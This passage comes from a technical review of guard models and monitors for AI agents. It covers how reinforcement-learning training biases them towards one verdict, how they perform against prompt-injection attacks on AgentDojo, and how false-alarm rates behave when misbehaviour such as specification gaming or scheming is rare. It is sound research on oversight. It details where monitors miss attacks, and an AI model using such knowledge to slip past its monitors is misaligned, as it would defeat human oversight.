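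The comparison is not entirely fair to fixed corrections, because Zheng and colleagues report only one pair of fixed weights and one upsampled mix, both of them strong. Milder weights, such as 1.2 and 0.8, might have come close to Balance-GRPO's result. The experiment shows that a fixed correction can easily be too large, but a well-tuned one may still work as well as an adaptive one.

### Effects on a guarded agent

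Zheng and colleagues also used the guards to screen a working agent's tool calls, blocking any call classified as unsafe and asking the agent to reconsider. Utility is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes, and attack success is the share of attacks that achieve their aim. AgentDyn is a suite similar to AgentDojo, but its tasks are longer and less predictable.

| Guard | AgentDojo utility | AgentDojo attack success | AgentDyn utility | AgentDyn attack success |
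|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.7% | 25.1% | 73.3% | 21.2% |
| Plain GRPO | 85.3% | 0.9% | 60.0% | 9.0% |
| Balance-GRPO | 90.7% | 1.2% | 66.7% | 9.3% |

Balance-GRPO removed all of the utility loss on AgentDojo and about half of it on AgentDyn. Attack success rose by 0.3 points on each suite, which is small compared with the reduction from having a guard at all.

Modest changes in the false-alarm rate can affect utility this much because the guard checks every tool call, and the agent makes about 4.2 per AgentDojo task. If the guard wrongly blocked 5% of harmless calls, and its errors were independent, it would interrupt about a fifth of harmless tasks.

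These results come from one trained model per method. Zheng and colleagues repeated StepGuard's evaluation three times but not its training, so we don't know how much results vary between training runs of the same method. A rise in attack success from 0.9% to 1.2% could easily be chance.

A further test used 100 real agent transcripts checked by hand, half of them unsafe. Balance-GRPO classified 38 of the 50 safe transcripts correctly, up from 34 with plain GRPO, and 44 of the 50 unsafe ones, up from 41. The guard could not have improved on both classes just by answering "safe" more often, but the sample is small and the total improvement is seven transcripts.

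Better data sometimes helped more than reweighting. When Zheng and colleagues added 1,000 examples of explicitly harmful requests to the reinforcement learning data, accuracy on the set of harmful agent tasks rose by 8.3 points. Plain GRPO and Balance-GRPO differed by only 0.7 points of overall accuracy in the main ablation. Many of the errors that remained after Balance-GRPO also seem to come from gaps in knowledge. Of 307 false alarms, 134 were legitimate uses of sensitive tools, and 79 were cases where the agent had safely handled suspicious content. Giving safe examples more weight would make the guard more lenient towards all tool calls, including dangerous ones.

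### Imbalanced batches and the limits on the weights

One of StepGuard's smaller experiments tests class imbalance directly. Zheng and colleagues switched off the accuracy factor and trained on batches with three unsafe examples for every safe one, and then on batches with the opposite ratio.

| Training | Accuracy, mostly unsafe batches | Accuracy, mostly safe batches | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
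| Plain GRPO | 79.6% | 84.0% | 4.4 points |
| GRPO with class-count factor | 81.5% | 83.3% | 1.9 points |

The class-count factor made the result less sensitive to the mix of safe and unsafe examples. It helped when most examples were unsafe and slightly reduced accuracy when most were safe. This difference makes sense if both runs began from the supervised model, which flagged too many examples. Training on mostly safe examples would then correct that bias, and the factor would undo part of the correction.

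Neither mix caused a full collapse under plain GRPO, since the F1 scores of 81.2 and 83.2 rule out a constant verdict at these accuracies. This is some reassurance about mild imbalance in agent guards. But the paper doesn't give separate accuracies for the two classes in this experiment, so the totals could hide a partial collapse. Training was also short, with one pass through 4,000 examples in about 63 batches of 64, and used a low learning rate. The figures are probably not comparable with those from the main ablation, where a similar mix of 70% safe examples gave 81.4% accuracy.

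The published weight range would make the class-count factor too weak for severe imbalance. With weights between 0.75 and 1.5, an example of the rare class can count at most twice as much as one of the common class. This equalises the classes only if the rare class makes up at least a third of the batch. At a base rate of 2%, each rare example would need 49 times the weight of a common one. For a monitor that cannot tell the classes apart, the capped weights would reduce the factor that multiplies the push towards "safe" by only about a quarter, from 0.96 to 0.705. Balance-GRPO with these settings therefore suits fine-tuning a monitor whose data are already roughly balanced. A developer with 2% malicious transcripts would still need balanced sampling or a much wider range of weights.

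### A detector rewarded for finding nothing

Su and colleagues applied a fixed weight to advantages in RL4HS, their hallucination detector, which reasons step by step before it lists unsupported passages. In one example, a restaurant description mentions catering services that are not in the restaurant's data. The trained model listed "catering services", while the untrained model listed nothing.

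The reward is the F1 score of the overlap between the characters the detector lists and those human annotators marked. If the text is clean and the list is empty, the reward is 1. Su and colleagues had already given both classes equal weight in the data, so the detector's drift towards empty lists came from how this reward was defined.

Normalisation turns this into a bias, as an example with groups of eight shows. Suppose the detector is given a clean text and a flawed one, and for each it returns four empty lists and four non-empty ones. On the clean text, the empty lists earn 1 and the others earn 0, so their advantages are +1 and −1. On the flawed text, the empty lists earn 0, and the others earn 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, depending on how well they locate the error. The average advantage is about +0.55 for the non-empty lists and −0.55 for the empty ones. Training on the clean text therefore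 pushes the detector towards empty lists almost twice as strongly as training on the flawed text pushes it away from them. Normalisation also gives the answer that earned 0.1 a negative advantage, although it was better than finding nothing.

Class-aware policy optimization, the remedy that Su and colleagues propose, multiplies every advantage on clean texts by 0.5, a value they chose by trying the trained model on validation data. In the illustration, it would make the two pushes nearly equal. They also tried the alternative of removing the division and paying less than 1 for an empty list on a clean text. In this table of results for their 7-billion-parameter model, recall is the share of unsupported characters that the detector marks:

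| Training | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 64.9 | 47.3 | 54.2 |
| GRPO with clean-text advantages × 0.5 | 62.9 | 51.2 | 55.9 |
| No division, clean-text reward 1 | 64.1 | 45.8 | 53.1 |
| No division, clean-text reward 0.5 | 62.2 | 49.4 | 54.7 |
| No division, clean-text reward 0.1 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 52.5 |

Under plain GRPO, recall declined gradually during training. With class-aware weights, it stayed stable, and the final detector gained 3.9 points of recall but lost 2.0 points of precision.

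Su and colleagues conclude that scaling the reward cannot solve the problem, but their results support only a weaker conclusion. Without the division, a smaller reward for clean texts raised recall, as the theory predicts. A reward of 0.5 gave a slightly higher F1 than standard GRPO, while 0.1 was too small and lowered precision by more than ten points. Scaling the advantage worked somewhat better than scaling the reward, but both changed the balance in the intended direction.

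The average F1 gain of 1.7 points also differed greatly between tasks. Most of it came from articles written from structured data, where F1 rose from 56.3 to 60.4. Summaries did not improve, and the results on question answering varied too much between runs to show a clear effect. In the original training data for the structured-data articles, flawed texts outnumbered clean ones by more than two to one. A detector that copied class frequencies would have marked too much in these articles, but recall on them was only 48.8% after training with plain GRPO. This is further evidence that the reward caused the bias.

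### An independent test of class-aware weights

*SOPO* criticises using a single number as the reward for this task, because that number has to reflect whether the detector found the error, marked all of it and placed the boundaries correctly. For a hallucination of only a few words, misplacing a boundary by one token can lower F1 from 1.0 to 0.2. The paper treats the need for class-aware weights as a symptom of this problem.

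Its own method uses a second language model during training. When the detector fails, the second model points out the first faulty step in its reasoning and asks a leading question, without revealing the answer. The detector then tries again, and each extra attempt reduces the reward. After training, the detector works alone and answers once.

The researchers trained 4-billion-parameter detectors with GRPO, class-aware weights and SOPO from the same starting point, so their experiment is an independent test of the weights. In the last two columns below, each of the 2,700 test texts counts as one case, which is flagged if the detector marks anything in it. The false-alarm rates are reconstructed from the published precision and recall and the number of texts that contain a hallucination (943).

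| Training | Precision | Recall | Hit rate on whole texts | False-alarm rate on whole texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 57.5 | 59.9 | 86.0% | 9% |
| GRPO | 66.4 | 55.1 | 80.5% | 6% |
| Class-aware weights | 62.2 | 58.7 | 84.8% | 9% |
| SOPO | 67.3 | 59.8 | 81.9% | 6% |

The class-aware weights again raised recall and lowered precision, but this time the two effects cancelled out. Average F1 over ten evaluations of each model was 59.75 with the weights and 59.49 without them. On whole texts, the weighted detector had almost the same error rates as the supervised one, so the weights roughly undid GRPO's drift towards marking nothing. SOPO reached an F1 of 63.34, with higher precision and recall than GRPO.

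SOPO probably works better because it creates new training signal, whereas a weight can only strengthen existing signal. When every answer to a hard text earns zero, a hint can turn one of those failures into a partial success. Filtering left 41% of sampled answers to contribute to the updates under GRPO and 48% under SOPO. The variety of answers fell to almost nothing by step 600 under GRPO and class-aware weights, but stayed higher under SOPO. The hints increased total training computation by about 19%. Hints for a yes-or-no monitor would need careful design, because telling the monitor that its first verdict was wrong reveals the right one.

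The class-aware weights did better on other datasets. Across a set of fact-checking tests that the detectors had not trained on, balanced accuracy was 72.6% with GRPO, 75.3% with class-aware weights and 75.9% with SOPO. A detector that has drifted towards finding nothing may lose more accuracy on unfamiliar text than on the kind it trained on, in which case the weights may be more useful than the results on the original test suggest. None of these comparisons includes repeated training runs.

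*SOPO* also objects to multiplying advantages after normalisation. GRPO's advantages add up to zero in each group, which reduces random variation in the updates, and the paper argues that an arbitrary multiplier destroys this property. This is true of a multiplier that differs between the answers in a group, such as SOPO's own penalty for extra attempts, and training became unstable when the researchers applied that penalty after normalisation. The argument does not apply to a class weight, because all the answers in a group concern the same text and get the same weight, so their advantages still add up to zero. Balance-GRPO's factors also keep the sum at zero.

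### Fixed and adaptive weights

A fixed weight is easy to understand and needs only one setting, but the developer has to find the right value. Su and colleagues found theirs with validation data, and the StepGuard ablation shows how badly a poor choice can turn out. The right value also depends on the model's starting point. Weights of 1.5 for safe examples and 0.5 for unsafe ones were at least a change in the right direction for a guard that flagged too much, but they would have reinforced the bias of the untrained base model, which passed nearly everything.

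Adaptive weights can adjust to a bias in either direction, so the developer doesn't have to specify which class to upweight. Zheng and colleagues also ran Balance-GRPO from that base model, and it closed the gap between the classes faster than plain GRPO did. The same rule had reduced the opposite bias in the main experiment. However, the developer has to choose a target, a multiplier, a deadband and limits on the weight.

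An adaptive weight can also respond to noise. Suppose a guard is 80% accurate on both classes and a batch has 32 examples of each. The measured accuracy gap between the classes would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points if all eight answers to an input were independent, and about 10 points if they always agreed. The real figure lies between these. The deadband is 2 points, so chance alone would trigger a correction in roughly 57% to 84% of batches. Most of these corrections would be small. A chance gap of 10 points gives one class a weight of 1.2, and the direction changes from batch to batch, so the errors should largely average out.

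The noise matters much more when one class is rare. At a base rate of 2%, a batch of 64 often contains only one malicious transcript or none, and with none, accuracy on the malicious class can't be measured. If the only malicious transcript is easy and the guard flags it every time, accuracy on that class is 100%. The accuracy factor would then give more weight to safe examples, which can push the guard in the wrong direction if it misses most attacks. If the transcript is hard and the guard misses it every time, the factor gives more weight to malicious examples, but this has no effect because all the advantages for that transcript are zero.

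Averaging the gap over many batches would make the measurement less noisy: with 32 examples of each class per batch, ten batches would reduce the standard deviation to between 1 and 3 points. At a base rate of 2%, ten batches would still contain only about 13 malicious transcripts, so a separate validation set with enough of them would give a better estimate. Averaging would delay changes to the weights, but StepGuard's gap took a whole run to narrow by about 14 points, so a delay of a few batches would probably do little harm.

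Averaging does not solve the problem of label errors. If 10% of the transcripts labelled safe are actually unsafe, a perfect guard would score 90% on "safe" cases and close to 100% on unsafe ones. An adaptive weight with a target of zero difference between the two accuracies would then keep pushing the guard to pass more transcripts, as if it were over-flagging. Hard but correctly labelled cases can have a similar effect, because equal accuracy may require the guard to make many avoidable errors on the easier class. The target value in Balance-GRPO lets a developer aim for unequal accuracies, but choosing it well requires knowing how many errors come from the labels and how serious each kind of error will be in use.

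## Observation: one-sided verdicts in released guard models

Controlled training experiments on agent monitors are rare, but anyone can test a released guard model. Such tests show that many guards strongly favour one verdict. The tests rarely show why, because guards differ in starting model, training data, prompt and definition of harm as well as in training method.

### Four models with opposite biases

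Zheng and colleagues trained StepGuard and also measured how often four other models judged safe and unsafe cases correctly. Three are guards for agents, and the fourth is the untuned general-purpose model Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

| Model | Safe cases correct | Unsafe cases correct | Balanced accuracy | Flip rate, safe | Flip rate, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG-Qwen3-4B | 26.5% | 98.8% | 62.7% | 6.3% | 0.4% |
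| ShieldAgent | 42.3% | 96.4% | 69.4% | 8.7% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 98.9% | 22.2% | 60.6% | 0.5% | 8.9% |
| TS-Guard | 94.4% | 74.7% | 84.6% | 0.7% | 8.6% |

AgentDoG caught nearly all the unsafe cases but also flagged almost three quarters of the safe ones. Its starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, has the opposite bias. Qwen's accuracy was 77 points higher on safe cases than on unsafe ones, while AgentDoG's was 72 points higher on unsafe cases. Balanced accuracy rose by only about two points, so on this test the two models differ mainly in which verdict they give more often. The prompts may explain part of the difference, since Zheng and colleagues ran specialised guards with their official prompts and the general-purpose model with a shared one.

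The published F1 scores imply that about 34% of the cases were unsafe. At that base rate, a monitor that called every case benign would be 66% accurate, compared with about 51% for AgentDoG and about 61% for ShieldAgent. At its published error rates, AgentDoG is more accurate than both a monitor that always answers "benign" and one that always answers "unsafe" only when between 43% and 96% of cases are unsafe. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the range is 5% to 56%.

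The flip rate appears to be the share of cases on which a model's verdict changes between repeated judgements. Each model's verdicts were less stable on the class it judged less accurately. This is partly because a model that is right on 98.8% of unsafe cases has few uncertain ones among them. The flip rates are small compared with the error rates. AgentDoG wrongly flagged 73.5% of safe cases but flipped on only 6.3%. On this reading, it was consistently wrong on at least two thirds of safe cases, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct consistently missed at least 69% of unsafe cases.

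Such fixed errors matter for GRPO because a group in which every answer is wrong provides no training signal. But training uses more random sampling than these tests did, so some of the fixed verdicts would probably vary.

### A guard with 71% accuracy that caught nothing

Zheng and colleagues tested Qwen3Guard, a guard for chat prompts and responses, three times on the 1,220 AgentDojo tool calls that Mou and colleagues had used for TS-Guard. Its accuracy was 71.1%, the same as labelling every call benign, and its F1 score was 0.0 every time, so it caught none of the 352 malicious calls.

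The hit rates and false-alarm rates below follow from the published accuracy and F1 scores and the number of malicious calls. They are approximate.

| Model | Accuracy | F1 | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 71.1% | 0.0 | 0% | 0% |
| ProGuard | 70.8% | 9.6 | 5% | 3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 73.0% | 26.1 | 17% | 4% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 86.6% | 72.6 | 62% | 3% |
| ShieldAgent | 65.2% | 61.2 | 95% | 47% |
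| AgentDoG | 53.7% | 55.6 | 100% | 65% |
| TS-Guard | 91.7% | 83.5 | 73% | 1% |
| StepGuard | 95.7% | 93.0 | 99% | 6% |

Qwen3Guard has higher accuracy than ShieldAgent and AgentDoG, although it caught no attacks and they caught nearly all of them. Mou and colleagues measured the same 91.7% accuracy for TS-Guard on these calls, but a hit rate of 89.5% rather than 73%. The hit rates may differ because the two teams converted TS-Guard's intermediate grade into a safe or unsafe verdict differently.

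Qwen3Guard has not collapsed in general. On 416 tool calls from AgentHarm, a benchmark of openly malicious requests to agents, it was 80.0% accurate with an F1 of 77.3. These figures imply that it caught at least 63% of the malicious calls, whatever the split between missed calls and false alarms. A prompt injection often makes an agent do something that looks ordinary, such as sending a payment, so a guard that looks for harmful content has little to flag. The zero therefore more likely comes from the guard's definition of harm than from a general tendency to answer "safe".

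Llama Guard 3 shows the same contrast, with an F1 of 26.1 on the AgentDojo calls and 82.3 on the AgentHarm calls. According to the RSafe paper, by a different Zheng and colleagues, the developers of the Llama Guard models used supervised fine-tuning. A guard can therefore label nearly all attacks of one type benign without any reinforcement learning.

### The same guard on other tasks

A guard's bias also depends on what it judges. AgentDoG was 88.7% accurate on R-Judge's 564 whole transcripts. Its scores imply that it correctly classified at least 77% of the safe transcripts and at least 82% of the unsafe ones, so its bias was much weaker than on single tool calls.

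On the 100 hand-checked transcripts that Zheng and colleagues used for StepGuard, AgentDoG caught 34 of the 50 unsafe ones and passed 23 of the 50 safe ones. TS-Guard, which Mou and colleagues designed for single tool calls, caught 17 unsafe transcripts and passed 39 safe ones. AgentDoG still erred more often by flagging safe transcripts, and TS-Guard by passing unsafe ones, but AgentDoG missed almost a third of the unsafe cases here, compared with about 1% earlier.

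Results with a working agent were even less predictable. ShieldAgent caught about 95% of the malicious AgentDojo calls in the fixed test, but when it screened a working agent's calls, 18.1% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 25.1% with no guard. With the untuned Qwen3-4B as the guard, only 12.3% of attacks succeeded, and the agent completed more of its ordinary tasks (93.0% against 85.3%). A blocked agent can try another call, which the guard may miss, but this may not explain the whole difference.

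ShieldAgent's over-flagging did the most damage on AgentHarm. There, ShieldAgent reduced the agent's score on harmful tasks from 22.8 to 1.3, but it also reduced completion of benign tasks from 70.9% to 18.7%.

### Monitors tested on matched pairs

*AutoMonitor-Bench*, by Yang and colleagues, measures one-sidedness more cleanly because each of its 1,505 examples of misbehaviour has a benign counterpart for the same task. With equal numbers of both, accuracy equals balanced accuracy. The examples are answers, code and reasoning, and only some resemble agent transcripts.

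There are three kinds of misbehaviour. The first is breaking safety or permission rules, for example by writing insecure code. The second is sycophancy and bias, where a hint in the prompt leads the model to a wrong answer. The researchers kept such a case only if the same model answered correctly without the hint. The third is specification gaming, where a model exploits a flaw in how its work is checked. Two annotators had to agree that the model had done so.

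Across the 22 models, those that missed more misbehaviour tended to raise fewer false alarms (correlation −0.54). On the line that Yang and colleagues fitted, a monitor that misses 10% of misbehaviour has a false-alarm rate of about 45% and a balanced accuracy of 73%, while one that misses 70% has a false-alarm rate of about 20% and a balanced accuracy of only 55%. The monitors that passed most inputs therefore both favoured one verdict and were worse at telling misbehaviour from acceptable behaviour.

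The prompt alone can change a monitor's bias. Yang and colleagues compared a prompt that asks only for a verdict with one that also requires quotations as evidence of misbehaviour:

| Monitor | Misses, verdict only | False alarms, verdict only | Misses, with evidence | False alarms, with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% | 32% | 25% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 41% | 13% | 53% |
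| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 15% | 36% | 7% | 58% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 39% | 20% | 36% |

Asking for evidence made three of the four monitors flag more benign work, perhaps because a monitor prompted to look for suspicious passages tends to find some. The fourth, Qwen3-14B, missed less misbehaviour and flagged less benign work. Error rates also varied with the kind of misbehaviour. With the verdict-only prompt, DeepSeek-V3 missed 1% of safety and permission violations and flagged 47% of their benign counterparts, but it missed 33% of sycophancy cases and flagged 21% of their benign counterparts.

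### Supervised fine-tuning can reverse a bias

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct on different parts of their training data, which contained no specification gaming. Each cell below gives the miss rate and then the false-alarm rate on code:

| Training data | Safety violations in code | Specification gaming in code |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59%, 29% | 49%, 35% |
| Safety violations in code | 0%, 3% | 86%, 6% |
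| Sycophantic answers | 21%, 67% | 7%, 89% |
| Everything | 0%, 2% | 70%, 7% |

The model trained on insecure code learned that task almost perfectly but passed nearly everything on specification gaming. The model trained on sycophantic answers flagged nearly everything. Balanced accuracy on specification gaming stayed between 52% and 62% in all four versions, so fine-tuning changed which verdict the monitor usually gave far more than how well it detected the misbehaviour.

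Class imbalance may have contributed, but the published breakdown of the training data is by type of task and doesn't show how many examples had each verdict. A second experiment suggests that class imbalance cannot be the whole explanation. After training on the sycophantic answers, the 4-billion-parameter model flagged 66% of benign answers of the same kind, while an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on the same data flagged only 18%. The class mix was identical, so the difference must come from the model or from chance variation between runs.

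### Why the cause is hard to identify

Among the guards in the AgentDojo comparison, TS-Guard and StepGuard are the clearest cases of GRPO training with a known class mix. StepGuard's training data were balanced, while TS-Guard's were 71% safe if controversial calls count as safe. Counted that way, TS-Guard favours the majority class, "safe", as expected under base-rate collapse. But this is weak evidence, because the gap between its accuracies on the two classes was 20 points in one team's test and 3 in the other's.

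Zheng and colleagues do not give the training method or class mix of AgentDoG, ShieldAgent or Qwen3Guard. Their measurements show that these guards can be one-sided, but do not link the bias to reinforcement learning or to the base rate of the training data. A proper test would be to train copies of one starting model on several class mixes, holding the prompt, labels and number of examples constant.

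Changing the definition of harm can shift a guard's verdicts without retraining. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), from Alibaba's AAIG group, tests Qwen3Guard with its intermediate "controversial" grade counted as either unsafe (strict) or safe (loose). Switching the 8-billion-parameter version from loose to strict raised F1 from 48.9 to 84.8 on RTP-LX, a multilingual set of prompts, but lowered it from 81.3 to 63.7 on the chat dataset ToxicChat.

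RSafe is a similar example. Zheng and colleagues, who developed it, tested it on WildGuardTest, which includes harmful prompts written to evade guards. The published scores and class counts imply that RSafe caught about 52% of these harmful prompts and flagged 3% of the harmless ones. When the researchers put WildGuardTest's own categories of harm in the prompt, those figures rose to about 62% and 8%. The weights were the same in both tests, so part of RSafe's apparent bias came from a mismatch between its definition of harm and the benchmark's.

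### Correctness rewards that worked

RSafe is also the clearest evidence that a guard trained with an accuracy-style reward need not be one-sided. Its developers trained it without a supervised first stage. They drew equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples from each source dataset, about 10,000 in total, and added prompts from OR-Bench, many of which look harmful but are not.

Reinforcement learning improved RSafe on all six of the main benchmarks. On XSTest, whose harmless prompts resemble harmful ones, accuracy rose from 76.9% to 97.0% and F1 from 37.4 to 81.6. These scores imply that the harmful responses RSafe caught fell only slightly, from about 6.9% of the test set to 6.7%, so nearly all the improvement came from removing false alarms. The researchers report accuracy and F1 but not accuracy for each class, so readers have to work out changes like this one themselves.

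Their comparison contains another misleadingly high accuracy. OpenAI's moderation model was 93.6% accurate on ToxicChat, but its F1 was only 24.6. About 7% of the dataset is toxic. If the test split has the same share, a model that labelled every prompt benign would be about 93% accurate, and the moderation model caught only around 15% of the toxic prompts.

*GSPR* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trains a second guard for prompts and responses, first by fine-tuning on 1,383 worked examples and then by GRPO with rewards for the format, the safety verdict and the category of harm. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the starting model, average accuracy on four familiar test sets rose from 78.3% to 85.7%. A version with neither the supervised stage nor the category reward reached 85.5%, so the simpler correctness reward accounted for nearly all the gain. With Qwen3-8B as the starting model, the simpler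 version improved accuracy only from 83.9% to 84.4%, while the full method reached 86.4%.

The category reward could favour "safe" verdicts, because their correct category is always "not applicable", while a correct "unsafe" verdict earns full marks only if the guard also picks the right kind of harm. RL4HS, the hallucination detector, drifted towards empty answers under a reward with a similar asymmetry. GSPR shows no clear sign of a bias towards "safe" on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful instructions. The guards trained from Qwen2.5-7B caught 97.2% of these instructions with the full method and 94.8% with the simpler one.

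The scores on HEx-PHI also show why accuracy by class matters. For every guard tested, the relation between accuracy and F1 implies that the set contains no harmless prompts, so a guard that flagged everything would score 100%, higher than any of them. In the main text, Li and colleagues name the datasets that GSPR's training examples came from, but not the share of examples that were unsafe. They also report their main results as accuracy and F1, which makes it hard to tell how far GSPR's training tested the danger of class imbalance.

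*YuFeng-XGuard* provides little evidence about correctness rewards. Its training section describes supervised fine-tuning on 2.8 million examples. The paper also mentions that the smaller version skipped a reinforcement learning stage, but the training section does not describe any reward. The main comparisons with other guards report F1 scores.

RSafe's results agree with the theory for balanced data, but they do not cover the case where one class is rare. Both RSafe and GSPR also judge chat text, which is usually much shorter than an agent transcript.

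### Measures that would reveal collapse

A developer can detect a collapse during training without knowing its cause, provided the training log includes the right measures. The table below shows what the constant strategies score at a base rate of 2%, where misbehaviour is rare, and at 90%, as in a training set made mostly of attacks:

| Strategy | Base rate | Accuracy | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
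| Always-benign | 2% | 98% | 0 | 50% |
| Always-flag | 2% | 2% | 3.9 | 50% |
| Always-benign | 90% | 10% | 0 | 50% |
| Always-flag | 90% | 90% | 94.7 | 50% |

A monitor that always answers "benign" gets an F1 of zero at any base rate, but one that always flags gets a high F1 when most transcripts are malicious. Both get a balanced accuracy of 50%, which reveals the failure, but balanced accuracy can't show the direction of a partial bias. AgentDoG and Qwen3-4B-Instruct had similar balanced accuracies, 62.7% and 60.6%, although one flagged most transcripts and the other passed most of them.

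The cheapest check is to compare the flag rate, meaning the share of all transcripts that the monitor flags, with the base rate. On the collection where 34% of cases were unsafe, AgentDoG flagged about 82% and Qwen3-4B-Instruct about 8%. The comparison also sets limits on the error rates:

hit rate ≤ flag rate ÷ base rate

false-alarm rate ≥ (flag rate − base rate) ÷ (1 − base rate)

If 2% of transcripts are malicious, a monitor that flags 0.5% of all transcripts can catch at most a quarter of the malicious ones, and a monitor that flags 12% must wrongly flag at least 10.2% of the benign ones. A flag rate equal to the base rate doesn't show that a monitor is accurate, because flagging transcripts at random could produce the same rate.

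Accuracy on each class shows whether the flags are correct. Ten batches of 64 transcripts at a base rate of 2% contain about 13 malicious ones, so a hit rate of 80% has a standard error of about 11 points. A fixed validation set with 200 malicious transcripts reduces that to about 3 points.

The share of mixed groups in each class shows whether GRPO can still correct the problem. Two monitors with a 2% hit rate can differ on this measure. If one has a 2% chance of flagging each malicious transcript, about 15% of its malicious groups of eight are mixed, but if the other always catches the same 2% and misses the rest, none are. The log should also record the share of malicious groups that are all wrong, to distinguish a collapsed monitor from a perfect one.

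Developers can detect collapse earlier in monitors that give their verdict before their explanation. YuFeng-XGuard's first token is its verdict, and the probability of that token serves as a confidence score. A developer who tracked the probability of "unsafe" on malicious transcripts could see it fall from 10% to 1%, even though the most likely verdict was "safe" throughout. For a monitor that reasons first, the probability depends on the reasoning in that particular response, so the developer would need to average over several responses.

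## Using a balance-trained monitor where misbehaviour is rare

The main objection to balanced training is that the monitor learns a false base rate. If half the training transcripts are malicious, the monitor gets the most reward by flagging any transcript that looks more like the malicious ones than the benign ones. If only 1% of transcripts are malicious in deployment, the same rule flags any transcript with more than a 1% chance of being malicious. The monitor has not collapsed, but most of its flags will be wrong.

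### Precision at a low base rate

Precision, the share of flagged transcripts that are in fact malicious, depends on the base rate as well as the monitor's error rates:

precision = p × h ÷ (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

After training with Balance-GRPO, StepGuard had a hit rate of 86.4% and a false-alarm rate of 21.6%. Suppose a monitor with these rates reads 10,000 transcripts, of which 100 are malicious. It catches about 86 of them and wrongly flags about 2,138 of the other 9,900, so its precision is about 3.9%. A reviewer would have to read about 26 flagged transcripts for each real case.

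A flag multiplies the odds of malice by the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate (h ÷ f). That ratio is 4 here, so odds of 1 to 99 become 4 to 99. For half the flags to be right at the same hit rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 0.9%.

The false-alarm rate also depends on what the monitor reads. On the AgentDojo tool calls, StepGuard caught about 99% of malicious calls and flagged about 6% of benign ones. At a 1% base rate, that would give a precision of 14%, which is better but still means six wrong flags for each right one.

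Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, gives the classic statement of this problem. The example is a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so only one record in 50,000 is part of an intrusion. A detector that flags all 20 of these records must flag no more than about one harmless record in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. If it flags one harmless record in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms are genuine.

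Axelsson expected security staff to start ignoring such a detector, but had to rely on studies of operators in places like power stations and paper mills, because nobody had run the experiment in computer security. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides some closer evidence. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, used to ask users by default to approve many of its actions. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, one approval request in each session showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

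These requests covered routine actions as well as suspicious ones, and the testers may have been less careful because they were not working on their own projects. Still, the decline within sessions supports Axelsson's concern that people stop checking when nearly every warning is harmless.

### How often agents misbehave in real use

The base rate in real use may be far below 1%. IT Brief Australia reports figures from OpenAI, which monitored tens of millions of work records from its internal coding agents over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation triggered the highest severity level, which covers behaviour such as coherent scheming.

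If there were only ten million records, that would be one moderate alert per 10,000, or 0.01%. At that base rate, a monitor that caught 86.4% of misbehaviour and wrongly flagged 21.6% of harmless records, as StepGuard did, would raise about 2,500 flags for each real case it caught. However, alerts are an imperfect measure of misbehaviour. OpenAI's monitor flagged every incident that employees reported separately, but both the monitor and the employees could have missed well-hidden misbehaviour.

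Anthropic took Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged and had a model grade them again for harm. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions manually, and in 2.4% of those where an automated guard, called auto mode, approved them. These percentages are closer to a precision than to a base rate because they exclude unflagged sessions.

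The share of sessions with a blocked action is also a poor measure of misbehaviour. At one customer, Gusto, auto mode blocked something in about 10% of sessions. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier version of the guard wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless tool calls. At that rate, a session with 26 checked calls would have about a 10% chance of at least one false block, even if the agent never misbehaved.

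### Correcting a score for the true base rate

One reply to the objection is to train on balanced data and correct the monitor's output afterwards. This works if the monitor outputs a probability. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the formula, which for two classes comes to:

corrected odds = monitor's odds × (odds of malice in use ÷ odds of malice in training)

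With balanced training data, the odds of malice in training are 1. At a base rate of 1% in use, the correction therefore divides the monitor's odds by 99:

| Monitor's score | Corrected chance of malice |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1% |
| 90% | 8% |
| 95% | 16% |
| 99% | 50% |
| 99.9% | 91% |

If a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the monitor should flag only transcripts with a score above 99%. If a miss is 20 times as bad, the threshold under Elkan's rule is a corrected probability of 4.8%, or a score of about 83%. The correction puts the cut-off in the right place but leaves the order of the transcripts unchanged, so it cannot make the monitor better at telling malicious transcripts from benign ones.

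Saerens and colleagues tested the correction on a small neural network trained on 500 artificial examples of each class. When one class made up 10% of the test data, the uncorrected network was 90.1% accurate, barely better than always predicting the common class. The correction raised its accuracy to 94.0%.

They also developed a method for when the new base rate is unknown. It starts with the training base rate, corrects every score, averages the corrected scores to get a new estimate of the base rate, and repeats until the estimate settles. When the true rate was 10%, the method estimated 14.7%, which was close enough to give 93.6% accuracy. The test included no rate below 10%, and an error of almost five points would be far more serious if the true rate were 1%.

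The formula assumes that each class looks the same in training and in use, and that only the class proportions differ. This assumption can easily fail for agent monitors. The malicious transcripts in StepGuard's training data are synthetic, and many of the safe ones are deliberately close variants of them. Keeping only the transcripts that produce mixed groups also changes what each class looks like.

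### Why a bare verdict is not enough

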